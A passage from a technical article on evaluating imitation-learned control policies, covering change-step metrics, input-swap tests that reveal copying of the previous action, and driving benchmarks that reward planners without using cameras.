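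When the ideal model acts alone, it sets off in the fourth or fifth frame, as late as the driver ever does. Always choosing the likelier action causes this delay, which is a very different failure from never setting off.

Probabilistic scores show the difference between this model and a copier. The ideal model gives the driver's actual change an average probability of 46%, the mean of the five probabilities above. If the driver changes pedals at 2% of steps, a past-only model gives each change a probability of 2%. Including the repeat steps between changes, the past-only model loses about 7.1 bits per change, and the ideal model loses log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. Observing the light therefore removes two thirds of the loss, but the model achieves only a fifth of the possible improvement in *S*.

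Allowing some error in timing also helps. If the expert is equally likely to react in any of five consecutive frames after a light turns green, a model that must predict the frame as soon as the light changes should choose the middle one. It will be exactly right 20% of the time, within one frame 60% of the time, and within two frames always. The tolerance should be about as wide as the variation in the expert's own timing. Evaluators still have to count false alarms, because a model that constantly changes its action will always have a change close to the expert's.

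Yu, Kim and colleagues scored the gripper this way because its command has only two values and switches at a definite step. In blocks from new demonstrations where the demonstrator switched the gripper exactly once, an ordinary fine-tuned policy switched at the exact step 50.6% of the time, within one step (a tenth of a second) 86.9% of the time, and within three steps 93.7% of the time. It missed the other 6.3%, and it switched in only 0.6% of the blocks where the demonstrator didn't. Counting only exact matches would have made the policy appear to fail half the time, even though it was nearly always close. The policy could not have copied the switch from the log, because it predicted all 20 steps from one observation.

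Timing probably accounts for some of the low scores in games too. With 50-millisecond bins, a key press that is one bin late counts as two errors, one in the bin where the model should have pressed the key and one in the bin where it did.

Sometimes the recorded change is only one of several good ones. Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2024), in *CoCo-Agent*, examined the first 500 predictions of an agent that operates a smartphone, on one part of a standard benchmark. The agent's action differed from the recorded one in 118 cases, but only 54 of these contradicted what the person was doing. For example, someone who has typed a search query can reach the results by pressing enter, tapping the magnifier icon or choosing a suggestion. Agents have improved since 2024, but a better agent would still be marked wrong for choosing a different good action, because only one is recorded.

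A model may also miss changes because its perception is poor or because it lacks information the expert had, like the siren in the earlier example. *C* does not distinguish these causes from copying. The errors provide a little more evidence, since a copier's wrong answer is always the previous action, whereas a model that misses changes for another reason will often pick something else if it has many actions to choose from. With only two pedals, the errors don't help, because the only wrong answer at a change is the previous action.

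### How many changes a test needs

A large recording may contain few changes. If *p* is 0.02, 10,000 steps contain about 200. The standard error of *C* depends on that smaller number:

$$\mathrm{SE}(C) = \sqrt{\frac{C(1-C)}{pN}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{200}} \approx 0.035$$

A model that predicts 60% of the changes therefore has a 95% interval of about 53% to 67%. If overall accuracy on the same steps is near 98%, its standard error is 0.14 points. Reducing the standard error of *C* to one point would take 2,400 changes, or 120,000 steps. At 20 frames per second, that is 100 minutes of driving instead of about eight.

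This calculation treats the changes as independent, but changes in the same episode share a road, a driver and the weather. If each episode contains *m* changes and the model's successes within an episode have a correlation of $\rho$, the standard error grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1 + (m-1)\rho}$. With 10 episodes of 20 changes each and a correlation of 0.2, the standard error more than doubles, from 3.5 points to 7.6. The 200 changes then give about the same precision as 42 independent ones.

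Evaluators can estimate confidence intervals by resampling whole episodes instead of single steps. Yu, Kim and colleagues did this with 300 new demonstrations, comparing their method with ordinary fine-tuning on the same resampled episodes to remove some of the noise. Their method switched the gripper at the same step as the demonstrator 3.2 points more often, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to 7.6, so the difference could be chance. When switches within one step of the demonstrator's also counted as correct, the difference was 4.6 points, with an interval from 1.9 to 7.1. Allowing this tolerance can make a real difference easier to detect because it removes errors that reflect only the demonstrator's timing.

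The usual standard error formula fails when there are very few changes. If a model misses all of 20 changes, *C* = 0 and the formula gives a standard error of 0. The Wilson interval, which Malyshau used for the share of Quake episodes completed, is 0% to 16.1% for 0 successes in 20, though it still assumes independent trials.

### What counts as a change when actions are numbers

For steering angles, the result can depend heavily on the threshold for a change. For example, a driver turning the wheel might produce these 11 readings: 0.00, 0.00, 0.01, 0.01, 0.03, 0.08, 0.16, 0.22, 0.24, 0.24 and 0.24. In the table, a step is a change if the steering moves by more than the threshold, and a prediction is correct if it is within the threshold of the recorded value.

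| Threshold | Change steps out of 10 | Accuracy of the copy baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 6 | 40% |
| 0.03 | 3 | 70% |
| 0.1 | 0 | 100% |

At the highest threshold, no changes are counted during the driver's full turn, because the wheel never moves by more than 0.08 in one step. Comparing each reading with one from half a second earlier would detect such a gradual turn. Either way, an evaluator should report results for several thresholds.

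The choice of threshold can change the switching rate even when the F1 score stays stable. *Automating SKILL.md Generation for Computer-Using Agents via Interaction Trajectory Mining* (2026) splits recordings of computer use wherever two neighboring actions differ by more than a threshold, which was tuned against known boundaries between skills. The F1 for those boundaries was stable for thresholds from the 40th to the 60th percentile of the differences. But a threshold at the 40th percentile marks about 60% of steps as changes, and one at the 60th marks about 40%, so the switching rate falls by a third over that range.

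Change-point detection, a more elaborate approach, divides a recording into stretches within which the movement looks uniform. A penalty on each extra division controls how many it finds. When Yu, Kim and colleagues raised the penalty from 2 to 8, the number of transitions per episode fell from 5.10 to 1.82. The success rate of the policies they trained with these labels hardly changed, but an error rate at transitions would cover quite different sets of steps at the two settings. *PRIMT* (2025), a method for learning robot rewards, uses the same algorithm with a penalty of 40 for walking and running, because its designers expected few major transitions in a steady gait.

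The robot-arm demonstrations came from a scripted simulator that can record when one part of a movement ends and the next begins, so the detected transitions can be checked against the scripted ones. With the penalty at 4, the value used in the main experiments, 82% of detected transitions were within three steps of a scripted one. But 30% of scripted transitions had no detected transition within three steps, so the "change step" labels contain errors.

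Comparing errors at change steps with errors elsewhere can also be circular. If change steps are the steps where the action moves a lot, a model's errors there will tend to be larger, just as errors in predicting house prices are larger for mansions. Yu, Kim and colleagues therefore compared each transition with other steps at the same position in the block where the demonstrated movement varied by a similar amount. Errors at transitions were still 1.34 times as large, with an interval from 1.15 to 1.56. The policy had some difficulty with transitions that the size of the movement doesn't explain, but much less than a raw comparison might suggest.

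Averaging over the parts of an action can hide a change as effectively as averaging over time. Each of the arm's actions consists of three numbers for position, three for rotation and one for the gripper. At transitions, the gripper accounted for about 1% of the fine-tuned policy's total squared error. Closing the gripper too late to grasp anything would barely change that total.

### Turn metrics in a CARLA study

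In *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, Kieto (2026) logged more of these metrics than most driving studies do. The policy learned from 3.3 hours of driving by the simulator's autopilot. It received the last five frames of camera images, laser scans, speed readings and points along the lane ahead, but not its past controls.

Average steering error was not enough on its own because the driving was straight in 89% of the data. The mean absolute steering value was 0.030, so a rule that never steers would have about the same average error. After one pass through the data, the policy's error was 0.056, worse than never steering. The released version, after ten passes, had an error of 0.013.

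Kieto defined a turning frame as one with steering above 0.1 in either direction, and computed precision, recall and F1 for these frames. F1 was 0.39 after one training pass, 0.78 after ten and 0.82 after more than fifty. Validation loss fell by more than half after the tenth pass, so most of that later improvement came from something other than better turn detection.

However, this F1 is calculated over turning frames, not change steps, and copying does very well on it. If a turn lasts *L* frames, the copy baseline misses the first frame and wrongly predicts a turn in the frame after the last, which gives precision, recall and F1 of 1 − 1/*L*. For a three-second turn at 20 frames per second, that is 0.98. Copying would beat the policy's best score of 0.82 on any turn of six frames or more. To measure responses to the road, the same formulas would have to count only the frames where a turn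 begins or ends.

Onset delay should measure how late a predicted turn begins. Kieto computed it as the first predicted turning frame minus the first real one, and plotted it without giving numerical values. Under this definition, one stray steering prediction before the turn makes the delay negative, and later turns in the same stretch are ignored.

Kieto's data split may also leave the validation set with few of the onsets that the metric is supposed to measure. For each recording and each direction, Kieto put the first 70% of the five-frame windows into training and the rest into validation. If a recording contains one left turn, its validation windows for "left" come from the last part of that turn, when the car is already turning.

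Kieto also found that R², a common measure of fit, was useless when computed on short, continuous stretches of driving. R² is one minus the ratio of the model's squared error to that of the best constant prediction. The steering hardly varied within each stretch, so a constant was almost exactly right and the ratio became very large. R² for steering was near −3,500, even though the average error was about 0.01. Kieto recommends computing R² once over the whole dataset, which avoids dividing by almost zero.

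Kieto observed the policy driving for hours on empty roads without a collision but recorded no route completions or infractions. We therefore can't tell from the study whether any of the turn metrics predicts good driving.

Kieto's most original metric is lagged error, which compares each prediction with the action recorded one, two or three frames later. If the error shrinks as the lag grows, the policy is anticipating the driver. If the error grows, Kieto interprets the policy as following the current action. But a copier's error would also grow, so forward lags can't distinguish a copier from a policy that responds on time. A lag of −1 could distinguish them, because it compares the prediction with the driver's previous action, where a copier's error is zero.

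## Experiments that show whether a model is copying

Every metric in the previous section compares a model's predictions with a recording. This comparison can show that a model misses changes, but not which inputs led to its predictions. In the traffic light example, suppose two policies receive the driver's previous action and the color of the light, but one copies the action and the other responds to the light. The table gives their outputs for every combination of inputs.

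| Previous action | Red light | Green light |
|---|---|---|
| Brake | Both policies brake | The copier brakes, the responsive policy presses the throttle |
| Throttle | The copier presses the throttle, the responsive policy brakes | Both policies press the throttle |

In a recording, the inputs that distinguish a policy that copies the previous action from one that responds to the current observation occur only at steps where the action changes. An experimenter can create such inputs at will by changing either the previous action or the observation and keeping the other fixed.

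A policy's success in closed loop doesn't show which inputs it uses. According to *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026), robot policies given instructions in words can do well on standard benchmarks while barely using the instructions, because they rely on cues in the scene.

Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, tested small networks on a braking task much like the one in the table. The network learns whether there is an obstacle and whether the brake light is on from the previous step, and it also receives three random numbers. It should brake only for the obstacle. The test compares the probability of braking in two situations, an obstacle with no brake light ($s_o$) and a brake light with no obstacle ($s_b$):

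$$c = \log p(\text{brake} \mid s_o) - \log p(\text{brake} \mid s_b)$$

If these probabilities are 0.9 and 0.05, *c* is about 2.9. For a copier with the probabilities reversed, *c* is about −2.9. Both situations occur in the training data, one when an obstacle appears and the other just after it has gone, so neither is unfamiliar to the network. Deeper networks were faster to learn to brake for the obstacle. A linear network made no progress, although a linear rule can solve the task.

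### Swapping one input for another frame's

Real policies have far too many possible inputs for such a table. In a swap test, the evaluator takes a recorded frame and replaces one input with the same input from another frame, called the donor. Let $u$ be the input to be replaced, $v$ all the others, and $u'$ and $a'$ the donor's input and recorded action. Two distances are informative:

$$\Delta = \lVert \pi(u', v) - \pi(u, v) \rVert \qquad \text{and} \qquad \delta = \lVert \pi(u', v) - a' \rVert$$

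$\Delta$ is how far the output moves, and $\delta$ is the distance between the new output and the donor's action. If a policy copies its previous action and the evaluator replaces that action with the donor's, $\Delta$ is large and $\delta$ is close to zero. Policies that generate actions from random numbers need the same random numbers before and after the swap, or the output may change by chance. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) follows this rule when it changes a robot's instruction and keeps everything else fixed.

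Yue and colleagues used swaps on a much larger scale, with models that play video games from the screen images and the player's true past actions. They replaced random frames with frames from other scenes of the same game, left the actions as they were, and used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how much the model's output probabilities changed. The divergence is zero if nothing changes. A swap that lowers the model's probability for a held key from 0.95 to 0.90 gives a divergence of 0.02 bits, while a drop from 0.95 to 0.10 gives 2.9 bits.

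This "causality score" generally rose with the size of the model and the amount of data, which suggests that larger models depend more on the images. But it kept rising after models had begun to overfit. The score measures only how much the output changes, so a model that reacts strongly to irrelevant details in an image can score high.

### A drone that repeated its last command

Lee (2026), in *Aero-VPA*, used both distances to find out why a cloned policy could not fly. The policy had to steer a simulated drone through a forest, visiting three to six waypoints. It received a camera image with depth, the direction and distance of the next waypoint, and 13 numbers describing the drone's state, including its measured velocity and the last command sent to the flight controller. It output velocity commands for the next 0.32 seconds. Lee cloned it from about 5.5 million frames flown by a planner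 that had access to the position of every tree.

On held-out frames, the policy's median error was 0.02 m/s. In simulation it completed none of 60 missions, crashing in 52% of them and running out of time in the rest. The expert's last command was within about 0.02 m/s of the next one, so copying it would have given about the same error. Copying is therefore a plausible explanation, but a policy that used the image could have had the same low error and then failed because its mistakes took it to unfamiliar places.

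Lee therefore ran swap tests on 5,000 held-out frames. The expert's commands in pairs of these frames differed by a median of 1.13 m/s. Replacing a frame's previous command with the one from a donor frame moved the policy's output by 0.85 m/s and brought it to within 0.31 m/s of the donor's command. Swapping the image or the waypoint moved the output by only 0.01 m/s.

To prevent copying, Lee cloned a second policy without the last command as an input. This policy relied on the measured velocity instead. Replacing that velocity with one from another frame moved the policy's output by 1.17 m/s, to within 0.21 m/s of that frame's command. The policy completed none of its 60 missions, and most of its crashes were into the ground.

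### Remedies that left the reliance in place

Lee then used DAgger. In each round, a policy flew 201 training missions while the planner labeled every frame and took over when the drone got into trouble. The policy trained after the first round completed 38 of 180 test missions by itself, or 21.1% (95% interval 15.8% to 27.6%). It completed 12 of the 60 missions that the cloned policy had also flown.

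After the second round, success fell to 12.8%. Lee used the data from three rounds to train four more policies, each with a change meant to discourage copying. Two received fewer inputs. The third used "state dropout", which replaced the velocity and the last command with their averages in half the training frames. The fourth used keyframe weighting, which gave more weight to frames where the command changed. A change of 0.1 m/s doubled a frame's weight, and changes of 0.9 m/s or more multiplied it by ten.

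The table gives the median change in output after each swap, in m/s, with the distance from the donor's command in parentheses. A dash means Lee gives no figure.

| Policy | Last command swapped | Velocity swapped | Image swapped | Held-out error | Missions completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 0.85 (0.31) | 0.31 (0.86) | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0% |
| Cloning, last command withheld | withheld | 1.17 (0.21) | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0% |
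| DAgger, one round | 0.96 (0.15) | 0.17 (1.02) | 0.02 | – | 21.1% |
| DAgger, two rounds | 0.93 (0.27) | 0.31 (0.99) | 0.02 | – | 12.8% |
| Three rounds, last command withheld | withheld | 1.10 (0.28) | – | – | 11.1% |
| Three rounds, last command and velocity withheld | withheld | withheld | 0.43 | 0.31 | 13.3% |
| Three rounds, state dropout | 0.83 (0.28) | 0.16 (0.98) | 0.04 | 0.04 | 15.6% |
| Three rounds, keyframe weighting | 0.88 (0.43) | 0.49 (0.97) | 0.03 | 0.03 | 15.6% |

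State dropout and keyframe weighting did not stop the policies from following the last command on expert frames. Only the policy without either motion input responded much to the image, but it predicted the expert's actions poorly and flew no better than the others. This policy still received the last command through another part of the network, which forecasts what the camera will see next, and swapping the command there changed the output by 0.33 m/s.

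Despite these results, the remedies may have an effect. Lee didn't train an ordinary policy on all three rounds, so we can't separate the effect of each remedy from that of the extra data. The keyframe weighting recipe also counted DAgger frames the same as demonstrations, whereas the other recipes counted them three times as much.

Finally, Lee added a safety filter outside the policy. It stores the obstacles that appeared on camera in the last 15 seconds and alters commands that would bring the drone too close to them. With the filter, the first-round policy completed 52.2% of its missions, and all six DAgger policies gained 30 to 34 percentage points, regardless of what they copied. Many crashes became successes, and others became timeouts. The filter did not change the policies' networks, so a rise in closed-loop success is not evidence that a policy has stopped copying.

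The success rate on the flights where DAgger collected its data could also be misleading, because the expert flew part of each mission. It rose from 73.6% in the first round to 94.0% in the third, but the policy used in the third round completed only 12.8% of the test missions when it flew alone.

All the results come from one simulator, with motionless trees and no wind, and Lee trained each recipe only once. The first-round policy beat the second-round one on the same missions (*p* = 0.03), but that test covers variation between missions, not between training runs. Individual missions also depended heavily on chance. The first-round policy completed 38 missions and the one with keyframe weighting completed 28, but only 12 missions were completed by both. Retraining could therefore change the order of the DAgger policies. The difference between 0.85 and 0.01 m/s in the swap test is much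 harder to attribute to chance, though it also comes from a single trained policy. Other researchers cannot yet repeat the swaps on the same frames because the expert's flights are not public.

### Blanking an input, or training without it

Blanking replaces an input with a constant instead of another frame's value. *DeRail* (2026) replaces every camera image given to a robot policy with the same single-colored picture and keeps the instructions correct. If the policy behaves as before, it doesn't need the images for that task. A failure is harder to interpret, because the policy never saw blank images in training and may fail only because they are unfamiliar.

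A constant used in place of an input can also give the policy information. When Lee set the drone's last command to zero, the policy still received a command, which was to hover. One test in *DeRail* freezes a robot's readings of its own position at their first value, which removes the updates but still gives the robot its starting position.

A smaller edit can keep the scene realistic. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) examines driving models that write out their reasons before they act. The experimenters remove the object given as the reason, such as a pedestrian, rerun the model, and measure how far its planned path moves. They report this distance relative to how far the path moves when they blank the cameras. If blanking the cameras moves the path by 2 meters and removing the pedestrian moves it by 0.1 meters,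 the model uses its cameras but hardly responds to the pedestrian.

Retraining without an input avoids strange combinations of inputs, since the new policy never learns to expect the missing one. Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When would Vision-Proprioception Policies Fail in Robotic Manipulation?*, trained robot arms with and without proprioception, the readings of the arm's own position and grip. Across eight simulated tasks, policies with only camera images succeeded in 73% of runs on average, and those that also had proprioception in 63%. The camera-only policies also did better in all six real-robot tasks. In a simulated bin-picking task with objects in places the demonstrations didn't cover, the success rate was 59% without proprioception and 32% with it.

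Removing the whole set of readings helped these arms, but removing only the last command did not help the drone. Retraining produces a different policy, though, so its success doesn't show exactly how the original one used its inputs. A policy may also do worse without an input that it had been using properly. Some of Lu and colleagues' tasks seem to need proprioception, because policies with both inputs beat the camera-only ones once the researchers changed how they were trained.

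### Reading the internal features

A probe is a small model trained to read some quantity from a policy's internal features. In a related test, Lu and colleagues froze the part of their network that processes images, discarded the rest, and trained a new output network to choose actions from the visual features alone. The resulting policy succeeded in 61% of runs on an assembly task, compared with 83% for a policy trained on images from the start. Training with proprioception had apparently made the visual features less useful.

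A successful probe shows only that the information is present. The network may compute the color of a traffic light but not use it to choose an action. *Encoded but Not in Control* converts the policy's intermediate features into actions at each layer, using the network's own output operations, and compares these actions under the original instruction and a changed one. This comparison traces the effect of the changed instruction through the network, so it comes closer than a probe to showing whether the information affects the action.

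A probe can also work on demonstrations but fail when the policy acts alone, as happened in Sobol Mark and colleagues' password task. Finding the previous action in the features is an imperfect sign of copying, because a responsive policy may retain that action without using it. The predictability that Wen and colleagues measured is also an imperfect sign.

### Impossible combinations and redundant inputs

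Statisticians have studied a similar test to the swap test for years. To measure an input's importance, they shuffle its values between examples and see how much the model's error grows. If inputs are correlated, shuffling can create impossible cases. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) gives retired children as one example.

*Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) shows this consequence with two inputs that nearly always rise and fall together. The training points lie along a diagonal, but shuffling spreads the test points over the whole square. Most of the measured importance then comes from regions where the model had little training data and predicts badly. In a simulation in *TRIP* (2025), shuffling gave two correlated inputs much higher importance than did a method that accounts for the correlation.

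The drone's swaps also created unfamiliar combinations, such as a last command to fly left in a frame where the drone was moving right. These could change the output a great deal even if the policy wasn't copying. But an erratic output would land near the donor's command only by chance, and the cloned policy's output did land near it. Closeness to the donor's action is therefore better evidence of copying than the size of the change alone.

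Swapping an input can also understate its importance when another input is correlated with it. In steady flight, the velocity and the last command carry nearly the same information, so either can replace the other. Swapping the velocity moved the first cloned policy's output by only 0.31 m/s. Once Lee withheld the last command, the same swap moved the new policy's output by 1.17 m/s.

Evaluators can detect such substitutes by swapping related inputs together. With state dropout, swapping only the last command left the output 0.28 m/s from the donor's command. Swapping all 13 state readings brought the output within 0.05 m/s of that command, even though the image and waypoint still came from the original frame.

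To avoid impossible combinations, an evaluator could choose donors whose other inputs are similar. For the drone, these would be frames with nearly the same velocity but a different last command. Such pairs occur mainly just after a command changes, because the simulated drone takes 0.24 seconds to start responding and then adjusts gradually.

### Swaps where the action changes

A policy may be right to disregard a swapped image. If a drone is flying straight through a clearing, an image of another clearing is no reason to change course. On the expert's own flights, the last command may even predict the next one better than the image does, because the planner knew about trees that the camera could not see. Most of Lee's expert frames came from steady flight like this. The median response over all 5,000 frames could therefore be close to zero even if the policy responded strongly to the image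 in the few frames where the expert changed course.

How much the first-round DAgger policy responded to a swapped image depended heavily on which frames were tested. The swap changed its output by a median of 0.02 m/s on expert frames and 0.17 m/s on frames from its own flights. In a tenth of the latter, the output changed by at least 1.41 m/s. The policy could use the image but had little need for it on expert frames. Although it responded to the image, it still failed in most missions.

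Swapping the previous action at change steps avoids much of this ambiguity because the recording shows that a new action was needed. Suppose a policy keeps braking when the driver sets off at a green light. The evaluator can leave the green light in view and change the previous action from brake to throttle. If the policy now presses the throttle, it was following the previous action. If it still brakes, it may have failed to recognize the light.

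When the policy does predict the change, the evaluator can turn the light red in the image, changing nothing else, to test whether the policy was responding to the light. A policy that was should go back to braking, while one that sets off because the car has been standing for 30 seconds will still press the throttle.

Lee doesn't report separate swap results for change steps, but Lu and colleagues compared steady movement with transitions in a closed-loop experiment. While a camera-only policy carried out the assembly task, they replaced its actions, ten steps at a time, with those of the policy that also had proprioception. The replacement made little difference during steady movement, such as moving forward, but clearly lowered the success rate when the arm had to locate the base or fit the parts together. An average over the whole task would have made this difference harder to see. Because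 the experiment swaps whole policies, it doesn't show which input is responsible.

Input swaps can also be run in closed loop. *Counterfactual Velocity Steering for World Action Models* (2026) gave a robot policy the wrong instruction, or replaced its camera images with those from an unrelated training episode. The replacement images played in order, so the scene kept moving, and the robot's readings of its own position stayed live. The policy was largely insensitive to the instruction, but the paper cautions against concluding that it never used the instruction, because the wrong one still changed the success rate.

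## Driving benchmarks: high averages without a response to the scene

The swap and blanking experiments examined particular policies. Driving researchers have also asked how high a planner can score on their benchmarks without responding to the road. In 2023, such a planner could match the scores of the best camera-based planners. Benchmark designers have since changed the recordings, the score and the simulator, but other researchers have found new ways to score well without seeing the traffic.

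### A planner without cameras

The usual test in 2023 used nuScenes, a dataset of about 1,000 driving scenes from Boston and Singapore. The planner received one moment from a recording and output the car's path for the next three seconds. The main metric was the average distance between this path and the human driver's. A second metric, the collision rate, measured how often a box the size of the car, placed at each planned point, overlapped another road user.

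In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (2023), Zhai, Feng and colleagues built AD-MLP, a small network that receives no images. Its input is 21 numbers: the car's position and heading in four past frames, its velocity and acceleration, and a command to turn left, turn right or go straight. Its average error was 0.29 m, against 0.37 m for VAD, a leading camera-based planner at the time. Its collision rate was higher, 0.19% against 0.14%, a difference of only two or three samples out of 4,819. Zhai and colleagues call their network an impractical toy and attribute its success to flaws in the test.

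They also added the inputs one at a time. With past positions alone, the error was 0.97 m. Adding acceleration lowered it to 0.49 m, then velocity to 0.35 m and the command to 0.29 m. The command is derived from the driver's later movement in the recording. It is "left" if the driver moves more than two meters to the left within the next three seconds. VAD received the same command, so the comparison is fair in this respect, but both models were given information about the path they had to predict.

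AD-MLP's past positions are also a questionable input, because a human driver produced them. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) therefore removed them in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* Their network, Ego-MLP, received only the command and the car's ego status, meaning motion measurements such as speed, acceleration and turning rate. They also retrained VAD and UniAD without ego status and scored a rule that continues straight ahead at the current speed. The table's last column shows a metric they introduced, the share of planned paths that cross the edge of the road.

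| Planner | Average error | Collision rate | Road-edge rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead at the current speed | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |
| Ego-MLP, no cameras | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| VAD, cameras without ego status | 1.25 m | 1.09% | 3.82% |
| VAD, cameras and ego status | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| UniAD, cameras without ego status | 1.03 m | 0.77% | 1.93% |
| UniAD, cameras and ego status | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |

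Driving straight ahead at the current speed is roughly the path-planning equivalent of copying the previous action. This baseline had a lower error than either camera-based planner without ego status. Li and colleagues found that 73.9% of nuScenes is straight driving, where keeping the current speed and direction is usually enough.

The road-edge rate separates the planners better, since Ego-MLP did worse on it than VAD and UniAD with ego status. But a useless planner can do well on this metric too. When Li and colleagues set VAD's speed input to zero, it planned to stay almost still, and its road-edge rate of 1.23% was lower than any in the table. The collision rate is just as easy to improve by making another metric worse. UniAD has an optional last step that bends the planned path away from other road users. In one version of the model, it lowered the collision rate from 0.62% to 0.51%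 but raised the road-edge rate from 1.72% to 7.83%.

### Blank cameras and a false speed

To find out which inputs VAD relied on, Li and colleagues changed them one at a time. When they blanked the images from every camera, VAD's object detection failed completely, but the error of the planned path rose only from 0.37 m to 0.46 m. When they left the cameras working and halved the speed input, the error rose to 3.19 m. Raising the speed input by half gave an error of 3.20 m, and setting it to zero gave 6.16 m. The error was nearly proportional to the change in the speed input, as it would be if the planner mostly multiplied speed by time.

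Any good planner has to take its speed into account, because a fast car can't stop within a meter. So a large response to a false speed isn't a fault in itself. The small response to blank cameras is better evidence that VAD barely needed them for this test. Blanking them still raised the collision rate from 0.33% to 0.54% and the road-edge rate from 2.47% to 3.71%. The cameras seem to have mattered in a small share of scenes, too few to change the average distance much.

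Codevilla and colleagues had already traced the inertia problem to the speed input in 2019. They ran their policies in a simulator, where a car that failed to start was easy to notice. The same failure is harder to notice on nuScenes, because the car follows the recorded drive whatever the planner outputs.

### An improvement in turns that raised the average collision rate

Li and colleagues also built a simple camera-based planner without ego status, then trained it to predict a map of the road from its images as well. This seemed to make the planner worse, since its collision rate rose from 0.59% to 0.89%, but the result looks different when the test is split by driving command.

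| Command | Approximate share of test | Collisions without map training | Collisions with map training | Effect on the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 87% | 0.40% | 0.91% | +0.44 points |
| Left or right | 13% | 2.25% | 0.78% | −0.19 points |

Map training cut the collision rate in turns by almost two thirds but more than doubled it on straight stretches. The last column shows each change multiplied by that type of driving's share of the test. Together they raise the average by 0.25 points, close to the published 0.30. With the same changes, the average would have fallen if turns had made up more than about 26% of the test, so the ranking of the two planners depended on how often the recorded drivers turned.

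The improvement in turns is less certain than these percentages make it look, because it is based on few collisions. If 13% of some 4,800 samples are turns, there are only about 630 turns, and the three-second collision rates of 4.84% and 2.05% amount to roughly 30 collisions and 13. Some of the improvement may also have come from better starting weights, because the planner with map training started from weights that another network had learned on a map task. With the same starting weights but no map training, the overall collision rate was 0.42%, but Li and colleagues don't split that result by command.

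As with Kieto's turning frames, a sample with a turn command also isn't necessarily a change step, because the car may already be turning.

### NAVSIM's filter and its new score

*NAVSIM* (2024) introduced a new metric and removed scenes that a car could handle by keeping its velocity constant. Before filtering, driving straight ahead scored 79 out of 100 on the new metric, compared with 91 for the human driver. After filtering, driving straight ahead scored just over 20 and the human driver about 95.

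The new metric no longer measures the distance to the human driver's path. A simulated controller follows the planned path for four seconds, and the evaluator scores the outcome. *S2Planner* (2026) gives the formula:

$$\text{PDMS} = NC \cdot DAC \cdot \frac{5\,EP + 5\,TTC + 2\,C}{12}$$

*NC* penalizes collisions that are the planner's fault, and *DAC* penalizes leaving the drivable area. Either can reduce the score to zero. *EP* measures progress along the route, *TTC* measures whether the car keeps clear of imminent collisions, and *C* measures comfort. Results usually appear on a scale of 0 to 100. A plan that makes no progress but is perfect in every other respect gets 7/12, or 58 points, so caution lowers the score relatively little.

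NAVSIM uses a simulator, but it is still largely an open-loop test. The planner receives input only once, from a moment in the human driver's drive, and other road users follow their recorded paths whatever the car does.

By 2026, leading planners nearly matched human drivers on this score. *Driving on Registers* (2026) introduced DrivoR, a camera-based planner that scored 94.6 after training on extra simulated data, against 94.8 for the human driver. A network given only ego status and the command scored 66.4, so the filter and the new metric seemed to have stopped the old shortcut from earning a high score.

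### Driving from memory

Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026), in *Driving on Memory*, tested how much of such a score requires seeing the current traffic. They replaced DrivoR's camera input with stored memories of the same place. The planner could receive features that DrivoR's image network had computed on up to ten earlier drives in the training data that had passed within 20 meters. These memories contain the road layout, the crosswalks and perhaps how busy the place usually is, but nothing about the cars, pedestrians or traffic lights in the scene under test. The planner also received its current ego status and the command.

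With these memories, the planner scored 91.1 on NAVSIM, against 93.7 for DrivoR with cameras. DrivoR without cameras or memories scored 72.9, and with a detailed map instead of memories it scored 86.6.

Löwens and colleagues looked at scenes in which the planner stopped for a red light or a crosswalk without seeing either. In most of them, the ego status already showed that the car was braking. The human driver had responded to the light before the test began, so the planner only had to continue braking as far as the crosswalk it had memorized. The driver therefore often first braked before the test started, and that was the one frame the copying rule would miss. The planner also drove slowly in places likely to be busy, which reduced its progress somewhat but avoided collisions over the four seconds.

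Löwens and colleagues repeated the comparison on other benchmarks. RealEngine and HUGSIM are photorealistic simulators based on real recordings. Scores are comparable only within a row.

| Test | No cameras | Memories | Cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM, version 1 | 72.9 | 91.1 | 93.7 |
| NAVSIM, version 2 | 28.3 | 45.0 | 46.7 |
| RealEngine, open loop | 65.6 | 87.1 | 86.6 |
| RealEngine, closed loop | 55.1 | 72.3 | 88.2 |
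| RealEngine, with inserted road users | 39.2 | 28.1 | 53.8 |
| HUGSIM, closed loop | 29.1 | 32.2 | 36.4 |
| Bench2Drive, closed loop | 11.6 | 34.7 | 61.0 |

The second version of NAVSIM adds a second test from views near the human driver's later position and lets the other traffic react, but memories still did almost as well as cameras. On RealEngine, memories matched cameras in open loop but fell 16 points behind in closed loop, with the same short horizon. In closed loop, the ego status after the first planning step reflects the planner's own driving and no longer reveals what the human driver was doing. The RealEngine results come from only 14 scenes, plus 21 tests with inserted road users.

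Each Bench2Drive scenario starts with the car standing still, so a planner can't infer the coming maneuver from the initial ego status. The planner with memories completed 9.5% of the routes, while the planner with cameras completed 30.5%. The planner with memories still completed all five routes in which another car merges from an on-ramp, because it always slowed down before the merge.

HUGSIM is also a closed-loop test, with runs of up to 56 seconds, yet cameras added only about four points. Löwens and colleagues suggest that its mostly straight routes require little interaction with other traffic. Even a long closed-loop run can't test whether a model responds to the scene if nothing in the run requires a response.

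These results show what the benchmarks reward, but they do not show that DrivoR ignores its cameras. DrivoR could respond correctly to every pedestrian and still score only 2.6 points higher than the planner with memories. DrivoR also does not seem to have memorized the test locations. When Löwens and colleagues removed Pittsburgh from the training data, the camera-based version's Pittsburgh score on the second version of NAVSIM rose slightly, from 39.0 to 42.7.

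### Turns that succeed on NAVSIM and fail in closed loop

*LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether leading planners can make an ordinary left or right turn, using 269 turns from the photorealistic closed-loop simulators HUGSIM, AlpaSim and Odyssey. Four of the six released models it tested had NAVSIM scores, between 88.6 and 93.7.

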